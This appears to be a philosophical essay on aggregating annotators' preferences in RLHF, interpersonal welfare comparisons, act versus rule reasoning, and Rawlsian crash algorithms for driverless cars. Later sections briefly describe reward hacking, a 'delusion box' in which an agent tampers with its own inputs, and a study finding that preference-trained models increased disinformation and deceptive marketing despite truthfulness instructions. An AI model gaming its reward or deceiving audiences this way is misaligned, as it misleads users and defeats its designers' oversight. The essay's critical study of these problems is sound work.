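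An annotator who misread the instructions and kept clicking on the worse reply could look like this in the data. Exact opposition on every feature is unlikely, and partial opposition has a smaller effect. But a method that protects individuals still needs some way to distinguish an unusual preference from a mistake. A utilitarian model needs this less, because a single mistaken annotator among 2,387 barely changes the average.

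Sorting people into groups reduces this problem, since one person's errors matter less in a large group. However, the maximin objective does not weight groups by size, so a group with 1 per cent of the annotators counts as much as a group with 99 per cent, though the smaller group's reward model is trained on much less data. If the program underestimates the small group's reward, it may keep training the model for that group when its members are already well served.

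Grouping hides differences within each group, as it did with the roads and drivers at the simulated junction. Suppose three equal groups get utilities of 6, 6 and 0 from one policy and 2 each from another. Maximin chooses the second policy. If the designer asks for only two groups and the program merges the second and third, the first policy gives the two groups averages of 6 and 3, so maximin chooses it even though the original third group gets 0. With a single group, the method is ordinary RLHF.

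The program groups people who make similar choices, and these may not be the groups a designer wants to protect. Speakers of a minority language, for example, might have much the same tastes as everyone else but receive worse replies. The program would spread them across several groups, and each group's average would obscure how poorly they were served. A designer could instead define the groups in advance, by language or region, but would then have to decide which differences between people matter. Either way, finding the worst-served group requires the groups' rewards to be on the same scale, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't guarantee.

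## Can learned rewards show who is worst off?

Learned rewards can't show who is worst off unless the designer adds an assumption that the data don't contain. A person's choice between two replies is evidence of which one suits them better, and repeated choices may indicate by how much. But a person who picks the better of two useless replies leaves the same record as a person who picks the better of two excellent ones. Unlike a utilitarian agent, a maximin agent has to tell these two people apart.

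### What each rule has to know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of statement about welfare:

- A level comparison: Ana is at least as well off with the cake as Ben is with his favourite.
- A unit comparison: Ana would gain twice as much from a change of dessert as Ben would lose.
- A zero comparison: Ben's welfare is above, at or below zero.

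Maximin requires level comparisons between people, because applying it means identifying the worst-off person. Maximizing the sum of utilities requires only unit comparisons. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug would relieve Ana's pain twice as much as Ben's can compare the benefits without knowing who is in more pain. Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person, so that it makes sense to say that someone's utility has doubled, but people's units needn't match.

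To see what information a rule uses, we can change the numbers and check whether the ranking of options can change:

| Change to the utilities | Sum | Maximin and leximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant for each person | Same ranking | May change | May change |
| Multiply by a different positive factor for each person | May change | May change | Same ranking |
| Apply one increasing curve to everybody | May change | Same ranking | May change |

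If changing the numbers adds or removes no information about welfare but changes a rule's ranking, that ranking depends on an arbitrary feature of the numbers.

### When only rankings count

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied the case with the least information, in which each person ranks the options and nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. He asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

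- It turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting, for example, fails the first, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

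Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if each person's utilities also measure the size of their own gains, as long as utilities can't be compared between people. The third condition lets the rule look at only two options at a time, so each person supplies two numbers. Changing the scale and zero point can turn 0 and 1 into 4 and 900, so the size of the gap between them is meaningful only relative to another gap, which would require a third option.

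Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to the people who give feedback in RLHF. Mishra concludes that no voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. The case for disclosure is good, but the theorem rules out less than Mishra suggests. Standard RLHF already breaks Arrow's third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, since adding reply C can change whether A or B gets the higher reward. The theorem also assumes that the feedback contains only rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out of Arrow's result is to use richer information about welfare, including comparisons between people.

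### How the information selects the rule

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out what becomes possible with each kind of comparison. They keep Arrow's third condition and add anonymity and Pareto optimality, which are also among Mandal and Gan's axioms. If the rule may compare gains but not levels, the only rule left is the utilitarian sum.

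The proof is short for two people. Suppose the options are (1, 9) and (5, 5). Without level comparisons, we can subtract 1 from the first person's utility in both options and 5 from the second person's without changing the ranking. The options become (0, 4) and (4, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. So (1, 9) is as good as (5, 5), and therefore better than (4, 4). The same steps work for any two pairs with equal totals.

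If the rule may compare levels but not gains, applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities can't change the ranking. When comparing (1, 9) with (4, 4), the rule can therefore use only the fact that (1, 9) puts one person below 4 and the other above it. It must rank (3.99, 1,000,000) against (4, 4) the same way. (1, 9) and (4, 4) can't tie, because (1, 10) would then also tie with (4, 4), and hence with (1, 9), which the Pareto condition forbids. The rule must therefore always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off person.

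d’Aspremont and Gevers exclude the second possibility with a minimal condition of equity, which leaves leximin. For larger groups, they also require that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking. Otherwise, a rule that gave priority to the median person would qualify too.

Nash welfare can use a separate unit for each person because its zero is fixed and it excludes negative utilities. A common zero that can move would not be enough. If we could move everyone's zero together and rescale each person separately, we could also shift each person's utilities separately by any amount. For example, if we add 1 to Ana's and Ben's utilities, triple Ben's, subtract 1 from both, and divide Ben's by 3, Ana's utilities are back where they started and Ben's have risen by two thirds. d’Aspremont and Gevers show that the information is then no richer than if nobody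 could compare people at all.

An agent's inability to compare levels doesn't mean it should be utilitarian. Pain levels still matter when a doctor can't tell which patient is in more pain. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that once comparisons between people are allowed, the natural assumption is that both levels and gains are comparable. An agent with both kinds of information could use either the sum or leximin, and would need some other reason to pick one.

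### The missing constant

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards does not change its predictions. Suppose a chatbot can give a brief reply or a detailed one. Group A's rewards are 2 for the brief reply and 0.5 for the detailed one, and group B's are 0 and 1. The table shows which reply each rule selects when only group B's rewards change. Each cell lists the brief reply's score first.

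| Group B's rewards | Lowest reward | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5: detailed | 2 and 1.5: brief | 0 and 0.5: detailed |
| 3 and 4 (adding 3) | 2 and 0.5: brief | 5 and 4.5: brief | 6 and 2: brief |
| 0 and 3 (tripling) | 0 and 0.5: detailed | 2 and 3.5: detailed | 0 and 1.5: detailed |

Adding 3 to group B's rewards makes group B appear better off than group A whichever reply the chatbot gives, so maximin picks the reply group A prefers. Subtracting 3 instead would make group B appear worse off under both replies, and maximin would pick the reply group B prefers. In every case the Bradley–Terry model predicts that members of group B will choose the detailed reply 73 per cent of the time, so the choice data can't show which constant is right, even though the constant determines whose preferences prevail. The constant still matters if the chatbot can randomise. With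 the original rewards, maximin gives the brief reply 20 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.8 to each group, but after the addition it gives the brief reply every time.

Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't determine the constant. Halpern and colleagues say that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to optimise any welfare function, and that asking for the best of three replies is similarly informative. This holds only if something else fixes the zero points.

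In their own example, one reply gives everyone a reward of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Maximin and Nash welfare both favour the equal reply. If we add 3 to the rewards of the half who prefer the equal reply, it gives the two halves 2 and 5, and the other reply gives them 3 and 4. Both rules now favour the unequal reply, although everyone would make the same choices as before. Asking people to pick the best of three replies doesn't help, because the usual model of such choices also depends only on differences in reward.

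### Choosing consistently and caring a lot

Adding a constant to one group's rewards does not change which option has the highest sum, but changing their unit can. In the last row of the earlier table, tripling group B's rewards reversed the utilitarian choice. Unlike adding a constant, tripling the rewards also changes the model's predictions, with group B now predicted to pick the detailed reply 95 per cent of the time. Choices can therefore determine the unit, but only if we assume that everyone chooses with the same amount of random error.

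Dong and colleagues include this error in their model. The probability of a choice depends on the difference in utility divided by a noise scale τ, which they set to 1 for simplicity. A utility difference of 1 with τ = 1 and a difference of 3 with τ = 3 both give a 73 per cent probability of choosing the option with higher utility. So if group B cares three times as much as its learned rewards indicate, but its choices are also three times as noisy, we cannot tell this from its choices.

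The learned scale therefore measures how consistently people choose. If people pick British spelling over American spelling 99 per cent of the time, the reward difference is 4.6. If another group picks the safer of two explanations of a medicine only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they are reading in a second language, the difference is 0.4. A utilitarian model would give the spelling more than 11 times the weight of the medical advice. Disagreement within a group also shrinks the difference. If 73 per cent of a group always want the detailed reply and the rest always want the brief one, the group's fitted difference is 1, however strongly each member feels.

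*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant factor. The learned reward then preserves each agent's ranking of outcomes, but a sum across agents could still be wrong if their factors differ.

Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which can indicate how strongly someone prefers a reply. A quick choice may mean a large difference in value. But some people read faster than others, so the researchers would still need a way to compare response times between people. A quick choice between two bad replies also doesn't show how badly off the person is.

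### A shared reference output

One solution is to choose an output that everyone can judge, such as a refusal to answer, and set its reward to zero for every group. All other rewards then measure how much better or worse an output is than a refusal. This determines the constant, but it assumes that everyone is equally well off when the chatbot refuses.

The assumption can change which reply maximin selects. Suppose that the original rewards for the brief and detailed replies did measure welfare, and that on the same scale a refusal is worth 0 to group A and −2 to group B. Members of group A can ask a doctor instead, while members of group B have nobody else to ask. Measured from a refusal, the brief and detailed replies are worth 2 and 0.5 to group A, and 2 and 3 to group B. Maximin now selects the brief reply instead of the detailed one. Group B looks better off on this measure because it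 started worse off and so had more to gain.

Nash welfare benefits most from this repair. Once each group has a zero, the units don't matter, so differences in how consistently groups choose can't affect the result. The result still depends on the choice of reference, and the agent has to avoid outputs that some group considers worse than a refusal. This may be acceptable to someone who sees the problem as a bargain and counts each side's gains over no agreement, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to help the worst-off.

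Multi-party RLHF uses a less visible reference. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study data in which the developer knows which party made each comparison. They describe each reply by a list of numerical features. A party's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of those features, with that party's own weights, plus a constant C₀ that is the same for every party. Their method has two steps:

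1. It estimates all the parties' weights together, on the assumption that they share a simpler underlying structure, and works out a range of plausible weights for each party.
2. It scores each policy by its welfare under the least favourable plausible weights, and selects the policy with the highest score.

The welfare function can be the average, the minimum or the geometric mean. With n comparisons per party, the upper bound on the welfare loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The shared structure lets each party's data improve the estimates for the others.

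Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that C₀ cancels out of every comparison, that other values may lead to different policies, and that their guarantees depend on the value they fix. They require it to be large enough to keep every reward positive, which Nash welfare needs. The size of a shared constant doesn't change which policy maximizes the sum or the minimum. But using the same constant for everyone is an assumption about levels, because it treats all parties as equally well off with a reply whose features are all zero, even if no such reply exists.

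In an example with one feature, length in hundreds of words, one party's weight on length is 1 and the other's is −1. The possible replies have 100 and 300 words. The short reply gives the parties C₀ + 1 and C₀ − 1, and the long one gives them C₀ + 3 and C₀ − 3, so maximin selects the short reply. If an engineer instead records length as the difference from a typical 400 words, the features become −3 and −1. The short reply then gives C₀ − 3 and C₀ + 3, and the long one gives C₀ − 1 and C₀ + 1, so maximin selects the long reply. Nash welfare also switches from the short reply to the long one. Every predicted comparison is the same under both ways of recording length.

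The caution in the second step doesn't protect against this, because it allows for errors in the weights but holds C₀ fixed. With enough data, the ranges of plausible weights shrink towards the truth, but the choice of zero remains just as arbitrary.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A designer can instead give each person's worst output a score of 0 and their best a score of 1, which removes the unknown constant and unit. Economists call the sum of such scores relative utilitarianism. Research on how much welfare RLHF can lose usually assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, but doesn't always require each person's utilities to reach both 0 and 1.

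The moral assumption is that everyone has the same amount at stake, so with only two options, relative utilitarianism is the same as majority voting. In the earlier example of a joke that seven people mildly enjoy and three find humiliating, the seven would score the joke 1 and leaving it out 0, and the three would do the opposite. The joke would total 7 and leaving it out 3, although leaving it out had the higher total on the original utilities.

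The scores also depend on which outputs are in the set. If the set contains only a brief and a detailed reply, group A's scores are 1 and 0 and group B's are 0 and 1, so the replies tie under both the sum and maximin. Adding an insulting reply that nobody would choose, worth 0.5 to group A and −9 to group B, raises group B's score for the brief reply from 0 to 0.9. This makes group B's complaint about the brief reply look trivial, and both rules now select that reply.

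The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two further problems with measuring welfare on a scale from a person's least preferred option to their most preferred. People with expensive tastes need more resources to reach the same score. People who have adapted to poor conditions may want so little that they score highly with few resources, and a maximin agent would not prioritize them.

### Regret

Another way to remove the constant is to measure each group's loss relative to the policy that is best for that group. The brief reply gives group A a loss of 0 and group B a loss of 1, while the detailed reply gives them losses of 1.5 and 0. Minimising the largest loss therefore selects the brief reply, even if 3 is added to all of group B's rewards. Tripling group B's rewards switches the choice to the detailed reply, because the losses are still measured in the units of the learned rewards.

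If we measure how well off people are by regret, everyone who gets their own best policy counts as equally well off. This seems wrong for someone whose best available outcome is still terrible. In the version of Harsanyi's antibiotic case where maximin requires treating patient B, B loses 1 unit if A is treated, and A loses 40 if B is treated, so minimising the largest regret means treating A. Many people would prefer that result, but it doesn't come from giving priority to the worst-off.

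In their work on MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about regret, which is each group's shortfall from its own best model. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change that shortfall. Their training objective instead uses reward levels and maximizes the lowest expected reward among the groups, but neither of their algorithms includes a step that puts the groups' rewards on a common scale.

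The win rates in their tests don't depend on the constants, so the reported gains for both groups still hold. But those gains don't show that the program was helping the worst-served group at each step.

### A common unit, and direct measures

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) treat utilities as sharing a unit when some change to the world raises everyone's utility by the same amount, whatever the starting point. In their simplest example, each person's utility is the amount they have of one good plus some function of another, so an extra unit of the first good adds 1 to everyone's utility. The change can also be more abstract than an extra unit of a good, as long as the same change has this effect on everyone's utility. They prove that a planner who relies on such a unit and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must maximise the sum of utilities.

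For a chatbot, the unit might be a minute of waiting. If group A would wait 3 minutes to get a brief reply instead of a detailed one, and group B would wait 6 minutes to get the detailed one instead, the detailed reply has the higher total, however consistently either group chooses. This assumes that a minute of waiting is equally bad for everyone, which is doubtful if one user is a nurse on a busy shift and another is retired.

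Caradonna and Raines don't claim that such utilities measure what people feel. They also find that there may be several possible units, and that choosing one can require further economic or moral reasons. When people's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare are all sums of comparable utilities in different units, so the dispute between these rules is about units. The theory doesn't provide the same basis for maximin, because even with a common unit, each person's utility can be shifted up or down by a separate constant.

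Level comparisons require some other kind of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that comparisons of resources, or of what people are able to do and be, have a clearer empirical meaning than comparisons of preferences. Rawls's primary goods are one measure of this kind. People outside philosophy are also interested in such measures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* mentions a United Nations expert group on alternatives to gross domestic product. Using such a measure involves the moral assumption that the chosen list contains what matters and that equal amounts leave people equally well off. However, someone with a disability may need a larger income to live as well as someone without one.

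A developer could record whether users solved their problem, how long it took, and how often the answers contained serious errors. Suppose a model answers medical questions correctly 95 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent of the time in Welsh. Welsh speakers' choices between pairs of Welsh replies will show which replies they prefer, but not that English speakers get better answers. Counting errors in both languages will show the difference, provided someone has decided that accuracy is what to equalise.

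## Are these theories meant to guide single decisions?

These theories are mostly not meant to guide single decisions. Utilitarians hold that producing the most welfare makes an act right, but many also think that people would produce less welfare if they tried to calculate this before every choice. Rawls offered his principle for the institutions of a whole society, not for small-scale choices like the one in Harsanyi's antibiotic case. So even with a perfect measure of welfare, a program that maximises the sum or the minimum at every choice may be doing something neither theory recommends.

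### Judging an act and choosing one

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the view that the right act is the one that maximises utility. Critics had objected that nobody can apply the theory to real situations, or that trying to do so leads to paradoxes. Bales replied that these are objections to a decision procedure, whereas the theory is an account of what right acts have in common. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, quotes a similar point from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who didn't expect anyone to work through his calculation of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement.

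An agent that applies the utilitarian criterion to each decision can produce less utility than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose that keeping a promise always produces 10 units of utility, while breaking it would produce 12 in 2 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. An agent that always keeps its promises averages 10. A second agent calculates each time and recognises every real exception, but it also mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary cases for exceptions, so it averages 9.55. By the utilitarian criterion, the first agent acts wrongly 2 per cent of the time, but a utilitarian should still prefer it. The second agent does better only if it makes this mistake in fewer than about 0.4 per cent of ordinary cases.

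*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) adds that some good things depend on not calculating. Railton imagines a man, Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is depressed, although the fare might do more good if given to charity. If Juan were someone who checked this first, the marriage would be worse, and perhaps his life as a whole would do less good. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in the way that does the most good, not to any particular way of making decisions. Juan can act out of love, provided he would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible.

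The philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they have learned, such as telling the truth. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those rules and to settle conflicts between them. Hare thought that an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only the critical level, but that humans need both. Hooker likewise argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure that relies mainly on rules.

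### Does a learning agent merge the two?

A computer calculates faster than a person, doesn't get tired and has no friends to favour, so it may seem closer to Hare's archangel than to a human being. Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that reinforcement learning removes the distinction between an agent's goal and its method of choosing. Rewards mark which results are good, much as pleasure does for a hedonistic utilitarian. The agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to and chooses accordingly. Maximising reward is therefore both its goal and its method, which Roff says makes it akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian.

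Roff uses the comparison to explain some familiar failures. Bentham thought that pushpin, a simple game, was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Similarly, an agent that collects points in a way its designer never intended does nothing wrong by its own standard. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" would give people any pleasant experience they liked while they lay in a tank. Its counterpart is Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which lets a learning agent alter its own inputs to receive more reward.

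This resemblance is mostly in form. Utilitarianism counts everyone's welfare equally, whereas a reward can count anything, including one firm's profits. Bench-Capon assigns the moral theory to the designer, who picks the utility function, while the agent only tries to maximise it. A designer can therefore accept the utilitarian criterion and still decide that the agent should follow rules.

A trained policy also needn't calculate consequences when it acts. Algorithms such as PPO compare returns during training, and the finished network turns a description of the situation directly into action probabilities. The policy is more like a set of habits that the designer selected for their results, which is close to what Hare and Railton recommend. (A planner that searches through possible futures before each move fits Roff's description better.) But the policy lacks anything like Juan's readiness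 to reconsider. Training keeps whatever habits led to reward, and if the reward was a poor measure of welfare, nothing in the policy will correct for that.

That is the main reason the distinction still matters for machines. Suppose a planner has 100 options that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 2.5. If the planner also has an option it knows is worth 1, it will almost always reject that option for one worth 0. More computing power makes this worse if it lets the planner consider more options without improving its estimates. With 10,000 options, the highest estimate averages about 3.9.

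El and Zou (2025) measured a gap of this kind in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained language models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred in sales, elections and social media. In one social media test, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. In a sales test, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. These increases in disinformation and deception occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so the size of the effect on real people is uncertain.

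Roff also objects that a utilitarian who follows rules will sometimes recognise that breaking one would do more good, and that keeping it in such a case is "rule worship". In the promise example, whether the agent should break the rule depends on how reliably it recognises these cases. An agent with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent should make exceptions, but one with a rate of 5 per cent shouldn't, however confident it is. For a trained agent, somebody has to estimate that rate by checking results against something other than the reward, because an agent that maximises a faulty reward will look reliable when judged by that reward.

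### What Rawls's principle is for

Act utilitarianism assesses individual acts, whereas Rawls's principle assesses a society's main institutions by the lifetime prospects they give people in different social positions. Once those institutions are just, Rawls doesn't require each transaction within them to benefit the worst-off. A court needn't award a disputed car to whichever party is poorer, and an employer needn't hire the poorest applicant, even if the tax system ought to favour people on low incomes. Testing every transaction separately would make it impossible for people to rely on contracts and make plans.

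A program that maximises the lowest utility in each choice ignores this limit, along with Rawls's use of primary goods and the priority he gives to equal liberties. The formula would allow the program to take away someone's right to vote if doing so raised the worst-off person's utility.

Some programs do help run major institutions. A system that allocates public housing across a country affects people's prospects for years, so there is a case for judging it by Rawls's principle, but no such case for judging the purchase of a dessert. Even then, the principle would apply to the housing system as a whole, including its rules on appeals and eligibility, and not necessarily to each allocation. The principle may also be hard to apply to systems that serve users in many countries. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which applies Rawls's theory to AI, reports Sen's objection that the theory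 is hard to apply globally, where no single set of institutions governs everyone.

### A Rawlsian crash algorithm

The most developed attempt to apply Rawls to single decisions concerns driverless cars. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben considers crashes in which every action endangers someone. His algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action and applies leximin to those probabilities. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule in Rawls's original position, since none of them would know whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian.

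*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, works through an example in which four pedestrians step out in front of a car with one passenger. The car can brake and continue straight, hitting the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall.

| Action | Survival chance of each pedestrian | Survival chance of the passenger | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
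|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

A utilitarian car swerves, while the Rawlsian car hits the pedestrians because that raises the lowest chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.05. The expected number of survivors is 2.78 lower than if it had swerved.

The number of people affects what Leben's car does only when the lowest survival chances are tied. If the passenger's chance of surviving the wall were also 0.05, the car would set aside one 0.05 under each action and compare the next-lowest chances, which are 0.05 for going straight and 0.99 for swerving. It would therefore swerve. If the passenger's chance fell to 0.049, the car would go straight again, with about 2.8 fewer expected survivors. No car could estimate the probabilities accurately enough to justify changing its action over a difference of 0.001.

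Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, describes in more detail how a car could do this. It would estimate the risk to each person from their speed and angle relative to the car, their age and size, and whether they are walking, cycling or inside a vehicle. He treats health as the primary good and uses survival to measure it. He rules out using social facts such as occupation or criminal record, which people had considered in the Moral Machine, an online experiment.

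In one version, the destination pulls the car forward, while each possible collision pushes it away with a force that depends on the harm to the worst-off person. The car moves in the direction of the combined force. Leben acknowledges that a strong enough pull from the destination could overcome the push from a collision, and accepts this. But the rule is then no longer maximin, because it lets the car trade someone's safety for progress.

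Age also complicates the choice of measure. Leben considers multiplying each person's chance of survival by the number of healthy years they have left. A person with a 0.5 chance of surviving and 30 healthy years left would score 15, while a person with a 0.8 chance and 5 healthy years left would score 4. The second person is therefore worse off on this measure, even though the first is less likely to survive. Leben thinks people in the original position might accept such a measure, but worries that it comes close to ranking people by their social value.

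### Keeling's objections

*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2018) rejects Leben's proposal. One of its arguments uses the Archimedean property, a standard condition on rational choices between gambles. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble that nearly always gives A and very rarely gives C should be better than B. Suppose one action gives 1,000 people a survival chance of 0.5 each, while another gives 999 of them 0.99 and the last person 0.49. For someone equally likely to be any of these people, choosing the second action would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing one percentage point and would otherwise gain them 49. Leximin still selects the first action, and would do so even if there were a million people and only one was worse off under the second.

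Keeling also doubts that the theory applies to probabilities of survival. Survival may be a primary good, but it isn't obvious that a chance of survival is one, so people in Leben's original position are choosing between gambles over a primary good. With complete information about who would live, leximin would save the greater number in cases of many against one. In the example above, the most likely result is four deaths if the car goes straight and one if it swerves, so leximin applied to those results favours swerving. The car goes straight because it averages over each person's possible outcomes before comparing people.

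Rawls's own conditions for using maximin don't fit the example well either. The rule secures a minimum of only a 5 per cent chance of survival here, and people care a great deal about having 99 per cent instead. The option it selects also includes the kind of outcome that people could hardly accept.

Philosophical Disquisitions reports two replies from Leben to the complaint that his car lets too many people die. The first is that people who really didn't know which position they would occupy might be more inclined to accept maximin. The second is that any rule a machine follows consistently will sometimes give results that seem wrong. The first reply assumes that this kind of uncertainty favors maximin, which Harsanyi and Keeling dispute. The second is true, but some rules give such results more often than others, and maximin can sacrifice any number of people for a tiny improvement in one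 person's chances.

Another objection concerns motorcyclists who wear helmets. If forced to hit one of two riders, both a utilitarian and a Rawlsian car will hit the one with a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Leben answers that such choices are too rare to discourage anyone from wearing a helmet, which seems right. He also denies that the car targets careful riders, because it is designed only to raise the lowest chance of survival. This is less convincing, since the careful rider objects to being hit because of someone else's carelessness, whatever the car was designed to do.

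### One crash or a rule for all crashes

Leben might reply to the point about scope that a rule used in millions of cars is more like a law than a single decision. He estimates that even if driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers, the United States would still have about 3,000 fatal crashes a year. Few of these would be dilemmas, but he notes that small differences in steering add up over a very large number of journeys.

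However, treating the algorithm as a general rule undermines his answer to the example. Suppose five people are equally likely to be the passenger or any of the four pedestrians in a future crash. Each person's chance of surviving is about 0.24 (1.19/5) if every car goes straight and about 0.79 (3.97/5) if every car swerves. Swerving gives everyone a better chance, so maximin selects it when applied to the rule, although maximin applied to each crash selects going straight.

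In reality, some people mostly drive and others mostly walk, so they wouldn't all gain equally. A person who always travels alone by car might do better if cars went straight. But such crashes are rare enough that the rule would barely change anyone's yearly risk, and the person in most danger on the roads probably faces that danger for other reasons. To help that person, a government would do better to start with speed limits and safer crossings.

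*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) uses more of Rawls's theory than Leben does. It interprets the principle of equal liberty as giving every road user a right to as much safety as is compatible with the safety of others. Differences in safety should benefit those most at risk, and when a collision is unavoidable, the expected harm should ideally be equal for everyone involved. Equality and maximin can conflict. If one action gives two people survival chances of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.9, the first is more equal but worse for both.

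It is also unclear whether engineers could install any such rule. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* discusses the objection that these rules assume a car that reasons from explicit principles, whereas much of a modern car's behaviour comes from neural networks. This is a problem for using the rules as a decision procedure, but engineers could still use them as a criterion by testing a trained car in simulated crashes and judging the pattern of results against them.

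### Who does the harm?

In a reversed version of the crash, the car is heading for the wall, the four pedestrians are on the pavement, and the car could save its passenger by driving into them. If the survival chances are the same as before, leximin again favours hitting the pedestrians, so the Rawlsian car would leave the road to hit them.

According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, a human driver who swerves into a pedestrian to save their own life acts illegally under German criminal law, though the law may excuse them from punishment. The same is true when swerving would save more people than it kills. Suppose the driver of a full school bus deliberately runs over a pedestrian on the pavement to avoid a crash that would kill every passenger. A utilitarian car would do the same, but under German law the driver has only an excuse, not a justification.

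In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid someone in its path if doing so would impose risks on others. He thinks even people who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one should accept this, because of how morality and the law distribute responsibilities among road users. A list of survival probabilities doesn't record who had which responsibilities, or who was safe until the car turned towards them.

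Rights raise a similar problem. John Stuart Mill argued that society should protect rights because this promotes general utility. Roff objects that rights then depend on what most people in a society feel strongly about, and can't protect anyone against the majority. A utilitarian can use the distinction between criterion and procedure to reply that agents should respect rights without calculating, because this does more good in the long run. Someone who believes in rights may welcome the behaviour but reject the explanation, since a person's claim not to be run over doesn't seem to depend on whether respecting it does more good in the long run.

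Leben's own design includes a right that overrides the formula. In his example, based on a real case in Tennessee, a care robot discovers gangrene in a patient's feet. Leximin favours amputation because it protects her health. But if she is able to respond and clearly refuses, her refusal rules out surgery regardless of the benefit, and the robot must do nothing even though she will probably die.

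Not everyone agrees that constraints of this kind show more respect for people, and Railton observes that consequentialists can also appeal to respect. Believers in constraints take respect to mean not using people in certain ways, while consequentialists take it to mean that everyone's good has an equal claim on us, so we should do as much as we can to advance it. The pedestrian on the pavement could appeal to the first kind of respect, and the children on the bus to the second.

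### Can any theory be rewritten as maximising something?

Some philosophers think that all these theories can be written as objectives. James Dreier argued in the 1990s that for any plausible moral theory, we can rank outcomes so that doing what the theory requires produces the best one available. The outcome has to include the act itself and who performed it. If a theory forbids lying, we rank every outcome in which the agent lies below every outcome in which it doesn't. Philosophers call this "consequentialising" a theory.

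A rule against lying is hard to express as an objective. Suppose an assistant must not lie, even to prevent two other assistants from lying. An objective that minimises the total number of lies would favour lying, because one lie is fewer than two. The objective has to count only the assistant's own lies, so each assistant needs a different one. If the assistant also must not lie today even to prevent two lies of its own tomorrow, the objective has to count only today's lies and must change every day. Today's objective then gives the assistant no reason to avoid a commitment that will force it to lie tomorrow.

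Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argues that some theories can't be rewritten as consequentialist ones if we keep the usual features of consequentialism, such as one ranking of outcomes for everyone. Dropping those features makes the claim that every theory can be rewritten this way easier to defend but less interesting, because consequentialism appealed partly by giving everyone the same goal, and the rewritten theories give each agent a separate goal at each time.

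A designer also can't use the rewritten theory to decide what to do in a new case. Its ranking comes from the original theory's existing verdicts, as with the simple reward of 0 for the right action and −1 for anything else. To rank actions that involve an unfamiliar kind of deception, the designer has to go back and ask why lying is wrong.

Risk also makes it difficult to represent a duty not to lie as a penalty. If the penalty for a lie is 1,000 units, an assistant will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling one for any gain above 0.1 units. If the penalty is infinite, it can hardly speak, because almost any statement could turn out to be a lie under some interpretation. Someone who believes in a duty not to lie would probably reject both policies. They would ask whether the assistant believed what it said and had taken reasonable care, rather than how to weigh lies against benefits.

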